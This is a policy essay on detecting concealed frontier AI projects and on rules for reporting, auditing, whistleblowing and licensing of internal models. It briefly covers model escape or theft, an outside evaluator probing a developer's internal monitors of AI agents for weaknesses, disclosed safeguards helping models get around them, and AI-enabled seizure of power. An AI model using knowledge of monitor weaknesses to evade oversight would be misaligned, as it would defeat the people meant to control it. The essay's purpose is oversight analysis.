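The risk that a model escapes or is stolen is much the same whether a company or a government develops it. Stix and colleagues note that many of their concerns about internal deployment would remain if governments took over the companies. A ministry can vet its staff more thoroughly and guard the building better, but foreign spies will also try harder to get in. Former American officials told the Washington Post that the NSA had used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years without telling the company. A group called the Shadow Brokers obtained the agency's tool for exploiting the flaw and published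 it in April 2017. A month later, attackers had built it into WannaCry, a program that locked computers around the world and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. The US government later blamed North Korea for the attack.

The motives differ more. The company might release the model too early because a competitor is about to release one, or use it to get ahead in research, but it also wants its customers' software to be safe. The ministry has no customers to lose, but it has foreign rivals and a reason to leave software flaws unrepaired so that its spies can use them. A court can fine the company or order it to compensate its victims, whereas governments are often immune from such claims.

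A ministry is also closer to the kind of power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar worry about, because it already commands soldiers, while a company would first have to persuade or deceive a state. The ministry's staff would also risk prison if they warned the public. However, selected legislators and inspectors can usually examine a secret government programme, and voters can eventually remove the minister, whereas there may be nobody outside a company with the right to ask whether its model exists.

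Moving the model from the company to the ministry would remove the commercial race and add some official oversight, but it would also bring harsher secrecy and make it easier to use the model for armed force. It would not help the hospitals, which have the same software flaws in either case and need someone to tell them.

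## How outsiders can find out, and which rules would help

An outsider who suspects a hidden AI project can look for the things it needs, such as electricity, chips and staff. These can show that a company is doing something large, but they rarely show what its model can do. Most of the proposed rules would therefore require companies to report what their models can do or let someone inspect them.

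### What a hidden project gives away

#### Electricity and buildings

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips draw about 130 megawatts, roughly as much as 100,000 American homes. A data centre of that size needs a large grid connection and a lot of cooling. Satellites can photograph it, and infrared cameras can detect the heat from its chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes infrared imaging as a particularly promising way to find concealed sites.

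A patient developer can make these signals much weaker by using fewer chips for longer. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 29 days on 100,000 chips of the kind described earlier. With 10,000 chips it takes about 290 days, but the site draws only 13 megawatts. The 2025 paper cites an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, so this one would not stand out. Using fewer chips would delay the model by eight or nine months, which is a long time in a field that moves this fast.

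Neither a photograph nor an electricity bill shows whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

#### Chips and suppliers

Only a few companies design the best AI chips, so their sales records would reveal most large buyers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) adds that data centres need many other specialised parts, whose suppliers also keep records. Governments that tracked each chip from the factory onwards could notice a project even if its owner had spread it over many small sites.

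Outsiders can't track AI chips well, as the wide range of one estimate shows. In 2025, the think tank CNAS estimated that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000.

Outsiders can find out even less about a company that rents chips. Google announced in April 2025 that Safe Superintelligence would use Google's chips, so the public knows one supplier but not how much computing power Safe Superintelligence gets.

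#### Hiring and company records

Hiring records can offer clues to a company's plans. American employers must file a form with the Labor Department to hire foreign specialists on H-1B visas, and the department publishes the job title, wage and place of work. A start-up that recruits dozens of engineers to run large chip clusters probably plans to train a large AI model. But job titles are vague, and online profiles can be false, as with the only Clearview AI employee listed on LinkedIn, who was fictitious.

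Company registers reveal more about who owns a firm than about what it builds. Estonia's register connected Eric Schmidt to his drone venture, while Delaware's did not name him. Financial filings show how much money a company has, but many private firms file very little. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) urges Congress to reverse 2012 changes that let large private firms avoid public reporting. It also proposes requiring listed companies to report AI incidents to investors. The proposed rules would cover AI's material effects on a business rather than its "abstract capabilities", so a company might still not have to describe an unreleased model.

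#### Staff who speak out

Employees can reveal information about AI projects that satellite images can't show. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that developers of advanced AI sincerely think it might wipe out humanity this decade. The Center for Data Innovation's *The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress* (2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. That July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including some chief executives, signed a statement asking the US government to help develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

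These statements show how worried some insiders are, but not which model worries them or what it did in a test. Robert Gruendel's lawsuit against Figure is more useful evidence because he gave dates and force measurements that a court can check. But such details are the ones that confidentiality agreements most clearly forbid people to share.

#### Incidents and leaks

The public first learned of Claude Mythos Preview in March 2026, before Anthropic meant to announce it, because the company had misconfigured the system that manages its web content. In April, on the day Anthropic gave its chosen partners access, an unauthorised group gained access to the model through a contractor. *Closing the AI Security Gap* describes both lapses and argues that security at the leading companies would stop criminals and rogue employees but not the most capable states.

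A leak can reveal that a model exists, and a break-in such as the one at Hugging Face can reveal what a model does when nobody stops it. But a company that keeps its secrets and trains a well-behaved model leaves neither kind of evidence.

### How likely discovery is

Most published work on detection is about states that might cheat on a treaty. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to check compliance, including a group aimed at covert projects. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, such as spies and whistleblowers, as highly feasible within a year, meaning that governments could use them soon, though they would not necessarily be likely to work.

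The formula for developers who decide independently also gives a rough estimate for leaks by staff. If each of *n* people has a probability *q* of exposing a project in a year, the chance of exposure that year is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. The physicist David Robert Grimes estimated in 2016 that *q* was about four in a million, based on a few exposed conspiracies, including the NSA's mass surveillance programme. At that rate, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 0.4 per cent chance of exposure in a year.

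AI companies leak far more than that. About two dozen people spoke to Axios about unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI. If the companies have 10,000 employees between them, that is about one in 400. With *q* at 1/400, a project with 1,000 staff would have a 92 per cent chance of exposure in a year, and one with 20 staff only 5 per cent. Both figures are crude, since people influence one another and those who know the most may be the most loyal. The comparison still suggests that a large laboratory can hardly hide that it has a strong new model, though a small one might be able to.

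A government could find out more than a journalist by combining evidence, for example by using a satellite image to choose a site and then inspecting it. But American officials generally need a legal reason to search a private building, and keeping a model secret is not usually illegal.

### Making companies report

#### Four kinds of information

Because existing laws leave the content of reports so open, Charnock and colleagues propose a list of questions in four categories.

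| Category | What a company would report | Main reason to object |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models compare with public ones; test scores; the share of internal computing they use | Competitors learn its research strategy |
| Usage | What tasks the models do; how long they work without human direction | Reveals valuable ways of working |
| Safety mitigations | How the company monitors the models, and whether its safeguards survived deliberate attacks | Helps attackers, or the models, get around them |
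| Governance | Who may use the models, for what, and what happens after an incident | Exposes weak management |

If companies will not answer every question, Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and what it would do about them, how its internal models' abilities differ from those of its public ones, what safeguards it uses, and what share of changes to its training process a human expert reviews. The last is especially useful because it is a number an inspector can check against the company's records.

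The reports would cover any model that does sensitive work, such as AI research or producing training data, even if customers can also use it. A company could not avoid reporting by releasing a model publicly while giving its own staff a version with access to everything.

Charnock and colleagues concede that outsiders may be unable to verify such reports. They think companies have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later embarrass them. That is optimistic, since a record can embarrass a company only if someone eventually learns the truth. They also mention that a company required to publish its findings may choose not to look very hard.

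#### The America First Policy Institute's options

The America First Policy Institute wants the government to learn about a model as soon as it equals or beats the developer's previous best on the government's classified hacking tests, even if training has not finished. It gives the president three options:

- interpret the voluntary review in the June executive order so that it includes access to undisclosed models;
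- require leading companies to give agencies such as the NSA access to them;
- have companies report regularly, perhaps monthly, on their models' test scores, computing power and weaknesses.

The timing is good because a company could not escape by never setting a release date. But the voluntary option would not cover a company that declined, and compulsory access might need a new law. President Biden used the Defense Production Act to demand information, a less sweeping demand than use of a model. All three options start with tests for hacking ability, and the institute would add tests for other dangers, such as biological weapons, only as models' abilities in those areas advance.

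#### Americans for Responsible Innovation

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, has worked out the most complete scheme. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported on 26 October that an ARI framework would let the US government see more of how companies use AI to develop new models. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), published in August, explains how this could work.

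The August blueprint copies the reporting rules for listed companies. A developer would file a confidential report each quarter on how far it had automated its own research, and another within four business days of discovering a material change. The reports would be based on figures that inspectors can audit, such as the share of computing power that AI uses without human direction and the share of the AI's output that a person checks. The public would get summaries of the parts about safety and oversight.

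ARI would also have the government set minimum safety standards and send examiners to check whether companies met them. In an emergency, senior officials could immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless they asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

The scheme would cover a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. The spending test makes little difference today. At $2 an hour per chip, 10²⁶ operations cost about $140 million, so a company that passes the computing threshold within a year normally passes the spending test too. If prices fell by a third, the spending test would begin to exempt companies that the computing threshold was meant to cover.

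### Rules that attach to a company

Whether a rule covers a model depends on how legislators define the models it applies to. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) points out that a broad definition burdens fairly harmless models while a narrow one misses dangerous ones. Internal models make a definition harder to write because companies keep so many kinds. *Closing the AI Security Gap* lists versions without safeguards, versions that researchers have trained to misbehave, and versions tuned for hacking. Some of these may never go through a full safety evaluation, since nobody plans to release them.

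A rule can instead apply to everything a company of a certain size does. In May 2026 ARI asked the White House to deny government contracts to developers whose models failed a security review. The requirement would cover companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI, according to CNA's *AI labs should pass safety review to get US government contracts*. Because either threshold is enough, a company with billions from investors and no sales would count as large based on its computing spending, whereas California's law would exempt it.

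The penalty for failing the review is weaker than the threshold, because a laboratory that doesn't want government contracts loses nothing. Anthropic's revenue kept growing after the Pentagon excluded it. Stix and colleagues suggest offering companies something they want more, such as energy or help with security, in exchange for information about internal models.

### Letting outsiders in

#### Evaluators inside companies

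An evaluator who works inside a company can check claims that an outsider has to take on trust. David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several weaknesses the company had not known about. METR later assessed the risks of internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and each company gave it access to its most capable internal models. Charnock and colleagues call this the first such assessment to cover several companies.

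In these cases METR had access only because the companies invited it. Anthropic could remove confidential material from METR's report on its research, and any of the four companies could decline next time. ARI would instead give a legal right of access to permanent teams of government examiners, like those the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, assigns to the largest banks.

Bank supervisors can find serious problems without getting them fixed. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks. Its supervisors had not forced it to fix the problems in time. Examiners in an AI company would likewise need someone willing to act on what they found.

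#### Independent audits

Illinois's SB 315 requires independent audits, which the California and New York laws do not. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let the Attorney General approve private bodies to certify AI models and given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits. AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would require auditors to enrol with the state before doing certain audits and let the public report auditors' misconduct.

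An audit can check whether a company follows its own safety framework, or it can judge whether that framework is good enough. The first is fairly easy, but a company with a weak framework would pass. ARI would let approved private auditors do the first kind once enough good ones exist, and would leave the second, harder kind to the government. Unlike SB 813, it would give companies no legal protection for passing. ARI is right about this, because a certificate that blocks lawsuits gives a company a strong reason to look for the most lenient auditor.

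In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would have the Commerce Department oversee private auditors (ABA Banking Journal's *Proposed bill seeks to establish federal regulation of AI* (2026)). In October, Anthropic circulated its own draft, which also requires independent evaluation. Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted* objects that the companies might pay the evaluators' salaries. ARI's remedy is to pass all fees through a fund run by the regulator and to cap how much of an auditor's income can come from one developer.

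Expertise is a bigger problem than money. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) criticised OpenAI's plan for a federal law because the plan's audits and evaluations depend on "unstated prerequisites". Auditors need agreed ways to measure danger, and many don't exist yet. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could develop them. Institute for Progress' *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* recommends giving the center at least $84 million a year. FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports that the Obernolte–Trahan draft would authorise $100 million. For comparison, Anthropic spent $100 million on computing and infrastructure every five days in 2025.

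### Protecting people who speak out

Ordinary whistleblower laws mainly protect employees who report that their employer has broken the law. A company can often build and hide a dangerous AI model legally, so these laws may not protect an employee who reports one.

California's SB 53 bars AI developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General, federal officials or their own managers about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. But this part of the law covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage critical safety incidents. An engineer who finds a problem in another team's model may not qualify, and contractors don't. It also doesn't protect anyone for going to the press.

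A Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect people who report a failure to respond to a substantial danger from AI, even if the danger breaks no law. The Obernolte–Trahan draft also contains whistleblower protections, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*.

Legal protection against dismissal may matter less than money when staff decide whether to speak out. Until May 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements let the company threaten to take back the vested shares of former staff who criticised it. It dropped the terms after they became public. Even if a company promises never to take back shares, a researcher whose shares are worth millions has a reason to keep quiet, because bad news could lower their value.

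### Licences and the power to stop

A company that needs a licence cannot proceed until an authority agrees, whereas a company subject only to a power to stop may proceed until the authority objects. The difference matters most when nobody is sure about the risk, because only a licence requirement makes the company wait while the authority delays or remains in doubt.

Senator Maria Cantwell's framework is close to a licensing system. Developers of covered models should not release them until an independent audit confirms that they meet the standards, according to Crowell & Moring's *Proposed AI Governance Framework* (2026). Anthropic's draft would let the government block a model only with a judge's approval, and only if there was an imminent risk that the model would kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic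 proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. Senators have discussed an intermediate option, in which developers would have to prove on request that they were taking reasonable care, and the commerce secretary could send government auditors to test their products (Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026)).

A licence required only before release doesn't cover a model that a company never releases. Legislators could require one before training or extensive internal use, as the FDA requires permission before a human trial of an implant. But the FDA has decades of evidence about how implants fail. An AI regulator today would often have to guess, and it would refuse some harmless models and approve some dangerous ones.

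### Publicly owned computing power

Governments can also build their own large computers. SB 53 set up a group to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for California. In 2025, Britain opened Isambard-AI, a supercomputer with about 5,400 advanced chips. Supporters hope such projects will let universities do research that only companies can afford now.

Public computing for AI is still modest in scale. The larger version of Apertus, the Swiss public model, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, that took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about a sixteenth of the threshold in California's law. Public machines can help outside researchers learn how models fail, and can help train the examiners and auditors that other proposals need. But because researchers would not have the weights of a company's private model, they could not use public machines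 to find out what it does.

### The proposals applied to four cases

| Proposal | A leading laboratory's internal model | A laboratory with no product | A drone venture split among several companies | A humanoid start-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on internal models | Helps, but nobody checks the answers | Fails if reporting is voluntary | Fails: questions are about AI research, not targeting | Fails: questions are not about injuries |
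| Government access to undisclosed models | Helps if the model is good at hacking | Fails if the company can decline | Fails: tests measure hacking | Fails: tests measure hacking |
| ARI's filings and examiners | Works if examiners can act | Works above 10²⁶ operations | Fails: its models are too small | Fails: its models are too small |
| Threshold on spending or revenue | Works | Works without any sales | Fails: it trains no frontier model | Fails unless it spends heavily on training |
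| Evaluators inside the company | Works while the company cooperates | Fails unless the law compels entry | Fails if they see only one of the companies | Helps: they could watch impact tests |
| Independent audits | Works once standards exist | Fails if the law exempts firms without revenue | Fails: the laws cover frontier models | Fails: the laws cover frontier models |
| Whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps less: few people know | Fails for contractors and most staff abroad | Helps, but usually after the danger arises |
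| Licence before release | Fails: no release | Fails: no release | Helps only before sale or use | Works for sales, not for prototypes |
| Public computing power | Fails: outsiders lack the weights | Fails: outsiders lack the weights | Fails: reveals nothing about the drones | Fails: reveals nothing about the robots |

Filings and examiners are the strongest combination for a leading laboratory, because examiners can check whether the filings are accurate. The same rules should cover a laboratory without a product once its spending passes a threshold, and they must be compulsory.

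Nearly all of these proposals miss the drone venture and the humanoid start-up because they were written with large language models in mind. Lowering the computing threshold would be a poor solution, since it would bring in thousands of harmless models. It would be better to base the rules on the machines themselves.

For the drones, it would help to require companies to disclose their owners. A US law passed in 2021 required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owned them, but the department exempted domestic companies in March 2025. If that requirement returned, officials could connect Schmidt's companies without an Estonian register. Armies could also refuse to buy an autonomous weapon unless the maker handed over all its test records, including those from related companies.

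Since 2021 the US road safety agency has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, although it does not approve the cars beforehand. A similar rule for humanoid robots could cover serious injuries and near misses, such as the punch that Gruendel says narrowly missed an employee. Officials would not need to understand a network with seven billion weights to apply it.

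### What the rules would cost

#### Leaks

Hackers can steal the secrets that a regulator collects. In 2016 they broke into the SEC's filing system and traded on unpublished company results. In January 2024 an intruder got into a system that held American chemical plants' security assessments, though the agency that ran it found no sign that data had been taken. The danger depends on what the reports contain. A list of weaknesses in a company's safeguards would be much more useful to a thief than the share of its code that humans review. Examiners could read the most sensitive documents at the company without taking copies.

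#### Small firms and incumbents

Europe's privacy law, the GDPR, provides some of the best evidence that rules can favour large companies. The economists Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found that after it took effect in 2018, websites used about 15 per cent fewer outside technology suppliers and the market became more concentrated, with Google gaining share. But the GDPR applies to companies of every size, while rules for frontier developers would affect only a few firms that can each afford a training run of $140 million or more. Charnock and colleagues expect most of the cost to come when a company first sets up its reporting, though they have not measured that cost.

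Incumbents could also gain by helping to write the standards, which may then suit their own methods. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws, including California's, although the company wrote in June that states should keep their full authority unless there was a strong federal law. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than a competing House bill. If only two or three audit firms were approved, newcomers could also be left waiting while established developers went first.

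#### Moving abroad

There is little evidence so far that reporting rules drive laboratories away. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and Anthropic and OpenAI still have their headquarters in San Francisco. Companies are more willing to withhold products from a market. Apple delayed several AI features in the European Union in 2024 and blamed EU competition rules, and Clearview AI no longer offers its service there. A strict licensing requirement might have a larger effect than a reporting rule, because it can stop the work.

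A frontier laboratory would find it hard to move abroad because it needs power, specialised staff and mostly American chips, whose export the US government can restrict. A drone company needs much less. Schmidt's venture was testing its weapons in Ukraine within a year of its founding.
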